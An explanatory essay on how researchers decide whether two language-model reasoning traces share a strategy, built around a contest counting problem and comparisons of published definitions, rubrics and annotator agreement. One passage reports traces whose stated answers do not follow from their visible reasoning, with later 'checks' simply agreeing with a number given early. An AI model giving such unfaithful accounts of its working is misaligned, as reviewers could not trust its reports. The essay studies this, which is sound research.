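# Judging whether two language-model reasoning traces follow the same strategy

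## Two solutions to one problem, and why their strategies are compared

A solution's strategy is the main idea it uses to reach the answer, apart from wording, notation and arithmetic. Two solutions to the same problem share a strategy if, by some stated definition, their main ideas are the same. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have to compare strategies because a model given the same problem many times writes a different solution nearly every time. The final answers often agree, but someone has to read the solutions to find out whether the methods do too.

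A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On a problem that takes several steps, current models write out their working before they commit to an answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), developers train "reasoning models" by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to write traces that are often thousands of tokens long. Many of these models put special markers around the trace. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses those markers to separate the trace from the answer, and treats the trace as a sequence of sentences. A run is one attempt at a problem, including both the trace and the final answer.

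Runs differ because of sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. Later probabilities depend on the drawn token, so a different word early on can change the rest of the solution. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens; at zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

Even taking the likeliest token every time does not guarantee identical runs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports that 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero included 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because a server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the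 order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounded sums. With code that kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. Small differences like these can grow more in long traces. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the responses of one small reasoning model could differ in length by up to 9,000 tokens depending on the hardware and the batch size, even when the model always took the likeliest token.

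*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduces self-consistency decoding, which makes use of the variation between runs. The method samples many runs and returns the most common answer, ignoring how each run reached it. The idea is that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to its one answer, while incorrect runs tend to give different answers from one another. With 40 runs per problem, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. (In studies of annotators, "self-consistency" instead means whether a person gives the same verdict twice.)

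But the vote counts only final answers. Forty agreeing runs could all have used the same method and made the same mistake, in which case more samples only strengthen the wrong answer (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026). Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The overall damage to voting was small because the models were also wrong less often. These figures cover only final answers, so they don't show whether runs that shared a wrong answer also shared a method.

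### The tower problem

The example throughout is a question from the 2019 AMC 10A, an American school mathematics contest. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes, identical apart from colour, and builds towers eight cubes high, leaving one cube unused each time. How many different towers are possible?

Art of Problem Solving's *2019 AMC 10A Problems/Problem 17*, a page of solutions on a site for contest mathematics, gives a "Clever Bijection" first. A bijection is a one-to-one matching. Take any tower of eight and put the unused cube on top: the result is an ordering of all nine cubes. Take any ordering of all nine and remove the top cube: the result is a tower of eight. The tower settles which colour the unused cube has, so each tower goes with exactly one ordering, and it is enough to count orderings. Nine distinguishable cubes have 9! = 362,880 orders. Swapping cubes of the same colour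 changes nothing, so this number has to be divided by 2! × 3! × 4! = 288:

9! / (2! 3! 4!) = 362,880 / 288 = 1,260.

The same page then solves the problem by casework, according to the colour of the unused cube.

- If it is red, the tower has 1 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes: 8! / (1! 3! 4!) = 280 towers.
- If it is blue, the tower has 2 red, 2 blue and 4 green cubes: 8! / (2! 2! 4!) = 420 towers.
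- If it is green, the tower has 2 red, 3 blue and 3 green cubes: 8! / (2! 3! 3!) = 560 towers.

The total is 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

The other solution is by GPT-5.4, one of four leading models that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked to solve contest problems in several ways for *Beyond Accuracy*. It uses inclusion-exclusion, which means counting too much and then correcting. If the child had unlimited cubes, each of the eight positions could take any of three colours, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 towers. Some of these need more cubes than the child has, because they contain at least 3 red, at least 4 blue, or at least 5 green.

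To count the towers with at least 3 red cubes, subtract those with none, one or two: 6,561 − 256 − 1,024 − 1,792 = 3,489. By the same method 1,697 towers have at least 4 blue cubes and 577 have at least 5 green. Subtracting all three numbers removes some towers twice, so the towers that break two limits have to go back in. There are 406 with at least 3 red and at least 4 blue cubes (280 with one green cube, 70 with four of each, 56 with three red and five blue), and 56 with 3 red and 5 green. No tower of eight can hold 4 blue and 5 green cubes, and none can break all three limits. So

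6,561 − 3,489 − 1,697 − 577 + 406 + 56 = 1,260.

The matching and casework solutions are closely related, although all three solutions seem at first to use different strategies: one matches, one splits into cases, and one overcounts and corrects. If the 1,260 orderings of nine cubes are grouped by the colour of the top cube, the groups have 280, 420 and 560 members and correspond exactly to the three cases. Random Math's *Problem 17*, another page of solutions, notes that the two arguments together lead to an extension of Pascal's identity, the rule that each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. Someone could still find either argument without noticing the other.

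A tower of eight that stays within the limits of 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green must fall one short of exactly one limit, so the towers left at the end of the inclusion-exclusion are the towers in the three cases of the casework. One reader might therefore call the inclusion-exclusion a roundabout version of the casework. Another might object that it doesn't involve working out which colour falls short, and that none of its six terms appears in the casework. Deciding between these views requires a definition of "strategy", and published definitions differ.

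To get judgements they can count, researchers use annotators, people who read items (here, pairs of solutions) and give each one a label, such as "same strategy". Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected two independent labels for each of 80 pairs of correct solutions. The labels came from a pool of 17 annotators who had degrees in engineering-related fields, knew some mathematics and worked from the same definition. The two labels matched on 64 pairs, an agreement of 80%.

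### What the comparison is for

One reason to compare strategies is to find out how training changes a model's range of methods. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models, the model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the reward depends on the answer, a model that always solves the tower problem by casework gets the same reward as one that can solve it three ways.

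Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the effect on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, for instance 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. Because a program can list every valid solution, they could compute coverage, the share of valid solutions that appeared at least once in 320 sampled runs per puzzle. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, the chance that a single run was correct rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while coverage fell from 0.337 to 0.111. Coverage also halved on puzzles that the model could solve throughout, so a lost ability to solve some puzzles does not fully explain the drop.

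Countdown is convenient because the program can also check whether two solutions are the same. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to solve a contest problem, so researchers studying ordinary mathematics have to judge whether two solutions use the same strategy. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), for example, compares seven training methods by counting the strategies among 32 runs per problem on 123 contest problems. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) attribute a sudden drop in accuracy late in training to the model's concentration on a single strategy.

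Accuracy alone would not show that a model uses a narrow range of strategies. Yang and colleagues tested four models on 80 contest problems. When asked for one solution per problem, the models solved 95% to 100% of them. The human solutions to those problems contained 217 strategies. When asked for several strategies per problem, the models produced between 110 and 184 valid ones, including some that were not in the human set.

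Comparing strategies has a second use after training, when someone has to choose among a model's runs. Lee and colleagues built sets of candidate solutions of equal size that differed in how many approaches they covered. Sets with more approaches did better, both when a majority vote picked the answer and when the test was whether any candidate was right. This fits the intuition behind self-consistency decoding that an answer of 1,260 is better supported when two different methods reach it than when one method reaches it twice. However, Lee and colleagues tested only problems for which they had found at least three workable approaches. In a related experiment, training a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry them out successfully.

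Researchers also use this judgement to check studies of what happens inside models. While a model writes, its internal units take on numerical values, called activations, and researchers can group runs by how similar these are. A grouping method will produce groups even if they do not match anything a person would recognise. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SliceGraph*, grouped 64 runs per problem by their activations. To check the groups, they asked annotators, who could not see them, whether pairs of runs used the same strategy. Huang and colleagues instead grouped two runs together when a training update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. They used a language model to sort the solutions by method, and found that pairs that shared a method were more strongly linked than pairs that did not.

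Researchers can avoid the judgement by designing problems for the purpose, though the tasks are then artificial. The benchmark in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) consists of algorithmic tasks with several valid procedures that all lead to the same answer, and each solution comes with a label for its procedure.

### Wording, described strategy and computation

Researchers can compare two runs by their wording, by the strategy that the wording describes, or by the computation inside the model that produced the answer. These comparisons are easy to confuse.

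Two solutions to the tower problem can use the same strategy in different words. Art of Problem Solving starts from nine cubes in a row and removes the last, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested, starts from a finished tower and adds the unused cube on top. Both describe the same matching, in opposite directions. Similar wording can also hide a difference in strategy. The matching and the casework both involve arranging coloured cubes and dividing factorials by factorials, but many readers would consider them different strategies.

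The computation is harder to determine, because an annotator comparing two traces has only the text. A model that writes out the three cases may have used them to get 1,260, or it may have reproduced the answer from its training data, and the written casework would read the same either way. Solutions to AMC problems are public, and Yang and colleagues allow that some were in the models' training data.

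A model's answer does not always follow from the reasoning in its trace. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that ended in wrong answers on a counting task. In 434 of them (62%), the returned number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces stated a number before any counting, and every later "check" agreed with it. The sample contains only wrong answers, so it does not show how often this happens in correct solutions. Researchers still disagree about how faithful traces are in general, meaning how far they reflect the computation behind the answer.

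Conversely, Chen and colleagues observe that two runs in different activation groups may still share a textbook strategy, because the groups reflect finer differences than those people name. Two models, or one model run twice, could write the same casework for the towers while their activations follow measurably different paths.

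## What counts as the same strategy

A definition of "same strategy" has to specify how much two solutions can differ and still share a strategy. Language-model researchers have set this limit in different ways since 2025, and some never set it explicitly. Lee and colleagues criticize earlier studies for leaving the comparison to a language-model judge, a model prompted to give the verdict, without defining the kind of difference they were measuring. The explicit definitions can be ranked roughly from coarse to fine, although the order can reverse for a particular pair of solutions.

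### From shared plans to shared steps

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one of the coarsest definitions. They train models with extra reward for correct solutions whose strategy is rare among the model's attempts at the same problem. They define a strategy as a plan for the problem or a way of breaking it down. Their judge is instructed to separate two solutions only if the overall strategies are "completely distinct", so solutions that differ only in a sub-step count as the same strategy. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula share a strategy even if they simplify it differently, while factoring into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different strategy.

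*Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups solutions by strategy at two levels of detail, with the aim of spreading a model's attempts evenly over the available strategies. At the coarse-grained level, solutions share a strategy if they follow the same underlying logic, even if the procedure varies locally. At the fine-grained level, the individual steps have to match closely. Wu and colleagues prefer the coarse level for most datasets and use the fine one when high-level categories are hard to define.

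Lee and colleagues specify what has to differ. Two correct solutions follow different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry;
- the structural definitions, meaning how the solver sets up the problem, for instance with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution;
- the viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or geometry without coordinates.

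Lee and colleagues' criterion is closer to a shared plan than the one-difference rule suggests. One difference is enough to separate two solutions, but they prompt their judge to do so only when the difference is substantial and changes the main route of the argument. The judge should usually merge two solutions if one sentence could explain why both work.

Yang and colleagues group solutions to a problem into strategy families by their single "decisive" move, the step that gives the argument its form. This move may be an insight at the start or a step near the end. A solution belongs to only one family even if it has several important steps, so the annotator has to decide which step matters most as well as whether two steps match.

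In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also reward a model for varied solutions, but they distinguish strategies more finely. Their prompt for mathematics begins with broad contrasts, such as algebraic versus geometric, then adds a rule that solutions with the same general approach are still different if they differ meaningfully in intermediate steps that are crucial to the solution. Lee and colleagues list this study among those without an explicit definition, which seems a little harsh given how specific the rule is.

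The definitions also differ in which solutions they cover. Wu and colleagues define strategies only for correct solutions, and Lee and colleagues compare only correct ones. Hu and colleagues have the judge sort all of a model's attempts, including the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues record validity separately, so a solution can belong to the casework family even if it contains a mistake. A definition restricted to correct solutions cannot be used to determine whether wrong answers share a method.

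### Labels for one problem and labels for all problems

Yang and colleagues define their families separately for each problem, so a label such as "casework" has no fixed meaning across problems. One problem can have several families that a textbook would call casework. In one of their examples, a player tosses a coin eight times, moving one step right for heads and one step left for tails, and the task is to find the probability that the player reaches +4 at some point. The human solutions fall into four families. One splits the possibilities by the total number of heads, and another splits them by the moment at which the player first reaches +4. Yang and colleagues treat these two as separate families even though both are casework.

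*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one library of 30 templates for every problem, with separate entries for strategies such as "bijection", "case analysis", "inclusion-exclusion", "modular arithmetic" and "angle chasing". Both treatments of the coin problem would presumably be labelled "case analysis", which would hide the difference between them.

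A global library lets researchers compare strategies across problems. Liang and colleagues labelled a human and a model solution to each of 4,895 problems, and found that the human solutions relied more on auxiliary constructions and symmetry, while the model solutions relied more on coordinates and algebraic manipulation. Yang and colleagues use local labels, so they can count how many families a model finds, but family 1 for one problem is unrelated to family 1 for the next.

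The library alone also can't determine whether two solutions use the same strategy, because a solution typically gets three to five templates. The matching solution to the tower problem uses a bijection and a basic counting principle (dividing by the number of ways to rearrange identical cubes). The casework uses case analysis and the same counting principle. If one shared template were enough, these would count as the same strategy, and so would nearly everything else in elementary combinatorics. Requiring all the templates to match would separate similar solutions over small differences in how finely they were described.

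### The tower problem under each definition

A fourth solution to the tower problem, a hybrid of the matching and the casework, helps distinguish the coarse definitions from the fine ones. Like the matching, it starts by putting the unused cube on top of the tower. It then counts the orderings of nine cubes in three groups, according to the colour of the top cube.

Only two verdicts in the table below are published, and Yang and colleagues gave both on the original three solutions. The other entries come from applying each written rule, and a careful reader could dispute some of them.

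| Definition | Matching and casework | Casework and inclusion-exclusion | Matching and hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan or decomposition (Hu and colleagues) | Probably different: one count or three | Probably different: separate cases or an overcount with corrections | Same: only a sub-step differs |
| Coarse-grained equivalence (Wu and colleagues) | Probably different | Probably different | Same |
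| Tools, structure or viewpoint (Lee and colleagues) | Different viewpoint: towers become orderings of nine cubes | Different tool | Probably the same: one sentence explains why both work |
| Decisive move (Yang and colleagues) | Different (published) | Same (published) | Probably the same |
| Crucial intermediate steps (Li and colleagues) | Different | Different | Probably different: the main count takes another route |
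| Fine-grained equivalence (Wu and colleagues) | Different | Different | Different, unless the tolerance is generous |
| Library of templates (Liang and colleagues) | One template in common out of three | One in common out of three | Two in common out of three |

Yang and colleagues put inclusion-exclusion in the same family as casework (middle column). None of the other definitions clearly supports this grouping, not even the coarsest.

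Their reason is in the inventory, where each family can have notes on methods that count as equivalent. The notes for the casework family list two. The first is "complementary counting based on cases". Inclusion-exclusion is a form of complementary counting because it subtracts the bad towers from the total, and the three ways of breaking a limit could be considered cases. The second is a generating function, a polynomial whose coefficients are the counts, described in the notes as an algebraic encoding of the same cases.

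The note on generating functions is right, and it is easy to check. For the towers, the polynomial is

(1 + x + x²/2) (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6) (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24),

with one factor each for red, blue and green. The number of towers is 8! = 40,320 times the coefficient of x⁸. The highest power in the product is x⁹, so a term in x⁸ has to take the highest power from two factors and the next highest from the remaining one. There are three ways to do this, with coefficients 1/144, 1/96 and 1/72. Multiplied by 40,320, they give 280, 420 and 560, which are exactly the three cases.

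Inclusion-exclusion, by contrast, counts overlapping sets of towers and never makes the split by underused colour described in the summary of the casework family. By Yang and colleagues' definition, its decisive move seems to be ignoring the limits and correcting for them afterwards. The verdict fits the wording of the notes better than it fits the definition.

A different verdict would presumably have added only one to the 50 novel strategies they report, because a valid solution that matches no human family counts as novel. But this verdict is one of the few they print in full.

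### When "same" does not produce groups

Most of these studies count strategies, so they need to sort solutions into groups. Whether verdicts on pairs can produce such groups depends on three properties.

A relation is *reflexive* if everything is related to itself, as each solution uses the same strategy as itself. It is *symmetric* if the order of comparison doesn't matter, so if the matching is the same as the hybrid, the hybrid is the same as the matching. It is *transitive* if it carries over from one pair to the next, so if the matching is the same as the hybrid and the hybrid is the same as the casework, the matching is the same as the casework. A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation. Every equivalence relation sorts its objects into groups that don't overlap, and any such sorting defines an equivalence relation.

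Reflexivity, the requirement that a trace match itself, is rarely a problem. Symmetry, the requirement that the order of the two traces not matter, can fail if the question has a direction. In their prompt for non-mathematical texts, Li and colleagues ask whether reading the second response would add substantially new information to the first. If a long answer contains a short one, the long answer may add a lot to the short one, but the short one adds nothing to the long one. For mathematics, they avoid this problem by asking only whether two solutions use different strategies.

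Transitivity fails more easily. Suppose an annotator sees the matching, the hybrid and the casework in pairs.

- The matching and the hybrid are the same, because both turn each tower into an ordering of nine cubes.
- The hybrid and the casework are the same, because both split by the colour of the unused cube and add 280, 420 and 560.
- The matching and the casework are different, because one counts everything at once and the other splits into cases.

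Each verdict is reasonable, but no grouping agrees with all three. Putting the three solutions in one group contradicts the verdict that the matching and the casework differ. Grouping the hybrid with only one of them contradicts the verdict that it follows the same strategy as the other.

Words like "meaningfully" cause trouble because they allow small differences, which add up along a chain of solutions until the first and last differ by more than the allowance. The problem is explicit in the fine-grained equivalence of Wu and colleagues, which lets steps differ within "tolerance thresholds". If the tolerance is one step, solution A can match B and B can match C while A and C are two steps apart. Yet their formal definition assumes an equivalence relation, which requires A to match C too.

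Clustering, the sorting of solutions into groups, removes the conflict by overruling at least one verdict, and the choice affects the results. Li and colleagues measure the diversity of a response by the share of the other responses that differ from it. For the three tower solutions, the scores depend on how someone settles the conflict:

| Treatment | Matching | Hybrid | Casework |
|---|---|---|---|
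| Keep the verdicts on pairs | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Put all three together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the hybrid with the matching | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Put the hybrid with the casework | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Li and colleagues use verdicts on pairs of responses to sort the responses into groups, then multiply each response's quality reward by a normalised diversity score. The same casework solution could therefore earn anything from no diversity credit to full credit, depending on a step unrelated to the solution.

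Lee and colleagues let the judge form the groups directly. They first divide a problem's solutions into batches of at most eight and have the judge cluster each batch. The judge then clusters one representative from each cluster, and every solution is assigned to its representative's final group. Suppose the judge puts the matching and the hybrid together in one batch, and the casework is in another. If the hybrid represents its cluster, the judge may merge it with the casework, which puts all three solutions in one group even though the judge never compared the matching with the casework. If the matching represents the cluster instead, the casework stays separate.

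Hu and colleagues avoid the batches by showing the judge all the attempts at a problem at once, eight in their experiments, and requiring it to put each attempt in exactly one group. The resulting relation is transitive because the groups can't overlap, but the judge might give different answers if asked about each pair separately.

Yang and colleagues get transitivity in a similar way, by giving each solution one family label and counting two solutions as the same if their labels match. The difficulty then lies in assigning the labels, because a hybrid solution must still receive one. Their coding prompt permits "uncertain" for a solution that overlaps several families, which at least records that the families did not fit.

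### An inventory of 217 strategy families

Yang and colleagues built their 217 families, an average of 2.7 for each of the 80 problems, from solutions posted on Art of Problem Solving. They deliberately included some problems with only one recorded solution, so that the inventory would not consist only of problems known for having many.

Geometry problems have more families on average (53 across 16 problems, about 3.3 each) than combinatorics problems (43 across 19 problems, about 2.3 each). Geometry may allow more methods. But because each problem has its own labels, the coders could also have drawn finer distinctions in geometry, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

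To test whether people agreed on the families, two pairs of coders worked independently on 30 of the problems, one pair on 14 and the other on 16. Agreement was high, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.865 (0.786 for one pair and 0.934 for the other). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

However, the coders had not always used the same names for strategies. Before calculating agreement, the team reconciled the provisional labels for each problem into common slots, then checked whether each coder had marked each slot as present or absent. The order matters because deciding whether two descriptions name the same strategy is the hard part of the task, and the team did this before measuring agreement. Suppose that for the towers one coder had listed a matching and a casework, and the other had listed a matching, a casework and a generating function.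 The coders agree completely if the team treats the generating function as a form of casework, but disagree on one slot if the team gives it its own. The kappa of 0.865 therefore mainly shows that the coders found the same strategies once someone had decided which descriptions matched. It is much weaker evidence that they would have drawn the boundaries between strategies in the same places.

The slots raise the figure in another way. The 30 problems contributed 180 slots, six per problem, although problems in the full inventory average fewer than three families. Both coders probably left many of the same slots empty, and each of those counts as an agreement. The coders agreed on 168 of the 180 slots. The published kappa implies chance agreement of about 51%, so each coder marked roughly half of the slots as present. Among the slots that at least one coder used, agreement would then have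 been roughly 86% to 89%, instead of the published 93.3%. That is still good agreement, although the alignment had already made the question easier.

The coders settled their disagreements by discussion and applied the resulting scheme to the other 50 problems. In a few cases, the team revised the families because of later solutions by language models, so the inventory is not entirely independent of the models that Yang and colleagues tested with it.

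Their published examples suggest that the level of detail also changes from problem to problem. In one, from the 2024 AIME (a harder contest in the same series), the task is to find the smallest positive integer m such that m⁴ + 1 is divisible by p², where p is the smallest prime for which this is possible. Solvers find that p is 17 and that a⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17 when a is 2, 8, 9 or 15, up to multiples of 17. They then write m = a + 17k and look for a k that makes m⁴ + 1 divisible by 17² = 289. The smallest m is 110, from a = 8 and k = 6.

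The inventory puts solutions that find k by expanding (a + 17k)⁴ in one family and solutions that use Hensel's lemma, a general theorem about this kind of step, in another. But for this problem the lemma amounts to the same expansion. The terms that contain 17² vanish, and both methods give the same linear equation for k. The notes for the Hensel family even list direct lifting, the other family's method, as equivalent. So Yang and colleagues separate two solutions that do nearly the same arithmetic, although they merge two solutions to the towers problem that share almost no numbers.

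Another example is a problem about the overlap of two triangles inside a hexagon. One model's solution cuts the overlap into a central triangle and three congruent side triangles. Yang and colleagues assign this solution to a family that simplifies the figure by a geometric transformation, although the printed solution doesn't transform the figure. It seems to fit better in their family of solutions by decomposition.

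The inventory is still useful for its main comparison, between the families people found and the families models found, because it applies the same families to both sides. But its total of 217 adds up units of different sizes.

### Is there a correct level of detail?

Researchers in mathematics education faced this question long before language models could solve contest problems. Yang and colleagues take their idea of a distinct strategy from Roza Leikin, who studies multiple-solution tasks, in which students solve one problem in several ways. In "Exploring Mathematical Creativity Using Multiple Solution Tasks" (2009), Leikin counts solutions as different if they use different representations of a concept, different properties of mathematical objects within one field, or properties from different fields. Her criteria closely resemble the list that Lee and colleagues use.

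Leikin's scoring is less all-or-nothing than most later work. For flexibility, a solution from a new group earns 10 points, one from an earlier group with a clear minor difference earns 1, and one that nearly repeats an earlier solution earns 0.1. A student who gave the matching, the casework and then the hybrid might get 10, 10 and 1. The scorer still has to group the solutions, but can give partial credit in borderline cases.

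Other education researchers draw much finer distinctions between strategies. Jon Star and Bethany Rittle-Johnson (2008) studied flexibility in solving equations, where it matters whether a student starts on 3(x + 1) = 15 by multiplying out the bracket or by dividing both sides by 3. Yang and colleagues explicitly treat such differences as too small to count as a new strategy.

Mathematicians have a version of this problem. They often call two proofs "essentially the same", and Timothy Gowers asked what this means in a 2007 blog post, "When Are Two Proofs Essentially the Same?" A natural test, whether a competent reader could turn one proof into the other by routine changes, seems too loose, because enough routine changes could probably connect proofs that nobody would call the same. In the chain from the matching to the hybrid to the casework, for example, each link is routine.

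Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue in "When Are Two Algorithms the Same?" (2009) that an algorithm can't be defined as a group of equivalent programs, because no suitable equivalence relation exists. This is partly because people's judgements differ and depend on what they want to do with the algorithm. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, while another divides and keeps the remainder. These look like different algorithms, but the distinction is less clear if the division is implemented by repeated subtraction.

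If they are right, the same probably holds for strategies, which are vaguer than algorithms. There would then be no fact about whether the inclusion-exclusion solution is really casework, so more careful annotation would not settle the question.

The purpose of the comparison can determine the level of detail, so a researcher doesn't need one that is correct for everyone. If the purpose is to decide whether two solutions with the same answer support each other, as in a vote among a model's runs, the useful question is whether one mistake could make both wrong. A small change to the problem shows how to answer it. Suppose the towers are seven cubes high, so that the child leaves out two cubes instead of one. The matching no longer works, because two unused cubes of different colours can go on top in either order, and one tower then corresponds to two orderings. A model that used the matching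 or the hybrid anyway would get 1,260 again. Casework by the colours of the two unused cubes gives the right answer, 805.

For this purpose, the hybrid follows the same strategy as the matching, and the casework follows a different one. Inclusion-exclusion is a third strategy, because it uses neither the matching nor a list of which cubes are left over. But if a teacher wanted to know whether students can split a problem into cases, the hybrid would belong with the casework. Either grouping can be correct, depending on the purpose.

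I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but a purpose usually narrows the choice without settling every pair.

Yang and colleagues used different levels of detail for the towers and the AIME problem, even though their purpose was the same for both. Labels made for one purpose can also mislead when someone reuses them for another.

The choice of level affects how much weight each attempt gets. Hu and colleagues weight each attempt by the size of its group, and at their strongest setting the weight is one divided by the number of attempts in the group. For example, eight correct attempts at the tower problem might consist of five that use matching, two that use casework and one that uses inclusion-exclusion. If the judge treats these as three groups, the inclusion-exclusion attempt has a weight of 1 and each casework attempt has a weight of 1/2. If the judge follows Yang and colleagues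 and merges casework with inclusion-exclusion, those three attempts each have a weight of 1/3. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "high-level strategy" depends on the task. But their prompt leaves the judge to state its own criteria before each grouping, so the judge may apply different definitions to two batches of attempts at the same problem.

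## Writing the instructions and the answer options

Annotators get the definition of "same strategy" from written instructions, called a rubric. A full rubric for comparing two solutions has a question, guidance on what to attend to, a list of differences to ignore, worked examples, answer options, and space for annotators to record their confidence and a short reason. Few published rubrics have all of these parts. When one is missing, annotators have to make up their own rule, and two people may make up different ones.

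### From the question to the worked examples

Small changes in the wording of the question can change the judgment. Lee and colleagues ask whether two solutions "use the same high-level mathematical approach". Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compare traces that one model wrote in two languages, and ask whether they reach the answer "by the same reasoning". These two questions could get different answers for the matching and the hybrid from the tower problem. Both turn each tower into an ordering of nine cubes, so most people would say they use the same approach. But the hybrid then counts the orderings in three groups, so part of the reasoning is different.

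The question also has to agree with the instructions below it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked six volunteers whether a trace includes "a change in thinking", but instructed them to answer yes only if the model had switched to a different method. A volunteer who forgets the instructions will probably say yes too often.

Lee and colleagues asked annotators to consider each of the three respects in their definition (tools, structural definitions and viewpoint), but didn't tell them that a meaningful difference in one is enough to make two strategies different. The matching and the casework use nearly the same tools, since both divide factorials by factorials, but their viewpoints differ. They therefore count as different under the full definition, but an annotator who expected most of the three respects to differ might call them the same.

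Annotators also need to know how to treat mistakes, or they may call two solutions different because one is wrong. Sun and colleagues tell their annotators that both answers are correct and that it doesn't matter which trace is better. Yang and colleagues use language models as coders and have them judge whether a solution is valid before looking at its method. They also warn the coders not to match a solution to a strategy family just because the final answer is the same.

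The lists of differences to ignore vary a lot. Lee and colleagues wrote one for their language-model judge after early versions treated solutions as different because of notation, formatting and checking steps. The list covers variable names, the order of steps, the level of detail, algebraic tidying, verification and "equivalent reformulations of the same core idea". The human annotators did not get this list. Sun and colleagues ask annotators to overlook only wording and translation, and they count a different logical order of the core steps as a substantial difference. Two traces that differ only in that order would therefore count as the same under Lee and colleagues' list but as different as possible under Sun and colleagues' instructions.

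The entry on equivalent reformulations could be too broad to help the annotator decide whether two traces follow the same strategy. Under it, the generating function for the towers and the casework sensibly count as one strategy. But the matching is arguably a reformulation of the casework too, since sorting its orderings by the top cube gives the three cases.

Worked examples can settle such points if they are hard. Yang and colleagues include four hand-coded examples in their coding prompt. The one they print in the paper is easy, with full confidence in every label, so it mostly shows the format. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had volunteers practise on a set that included eight labelled examples, with immediate feedback. Sun and colleagues had all the annotators for a language pair label the same practice items, meet to settle the edge cases, and then label the rest independently. Practice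 like this should make annotators more consistent, but their later agreement partly reflects what they decided at the meeting, and a new annotator with only the written rubric might do worse.

### Answer options, confidence and reasons

Lee and colleagues gave annotators a forced choice between "same approach" and "different approach". This gives every pair a usable label and makes the results easy to count, but the labels don't show whether an annotator was sure or nearly guessing.

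Adding an "uncertain" option makes the difficult pairs visible, but the researcher then has to decide how to count them. If annotators chose it for 10 of 40 pairs, counting those ten as "same" instead of "different" would raise the share of "same" verdicts by 25 percentage points. The answer is also hard to interpret, since an annotator may be uncertain because the trace is muddled, the mathematics is too hard, or the definition doesn't decide the case. Only the last of these problems calls for a better definition. Yang and colleagues allow the answer only if a solution is too vague or incomplete to classify, or overlaps several families.

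Sun and colleagues use a scale with three steps: "same", "partially different" and "substantially different". An annotator can be sure that two solutions partly differ, so the middle step doesn't mean "uncertain". It also helps with the chain of tower solutions that pairwise verdicts could not sort into groups. The matching and the hybrid are partially different, as are the hybrid and the casework, and the matching and the casework are substantially different. These verdicts don't contradict one another. But sorting the solutions into groups still requires counting "partially different" as either "same" or "different". Counting it as "same" brings back the contradiction, and counting it as "different" makes all three solutions separate strategies.

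On the same form, annotators mark the kind of difference with separate tags for wording, granularity (the same content in more or fewer steps), a missing step, strategy, order, or something else. In the last field, they answer yes or no to whether the difference would change what a reviewer concludes from the trace.

The tags let researchers apply another definition later. For instance, a researcher who shares the view behind Lee and colleagues' list could count pairs that differ only in order or granularity as the same without consulting the annotators again. But annotators skip the tags for pairs they call the same, so researchers can't use the tags to count the pairs that differed only in wording, a count that would be useful in a study of surface differences.

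Adding fields to the form also means that annotators need more time or give each field less attention. The four English-Chinese annotators labelled an average of at least 30 pairs each, and each spent under 30 minutes in total, which is less than a minute per pair to read two traces and fill in the form.

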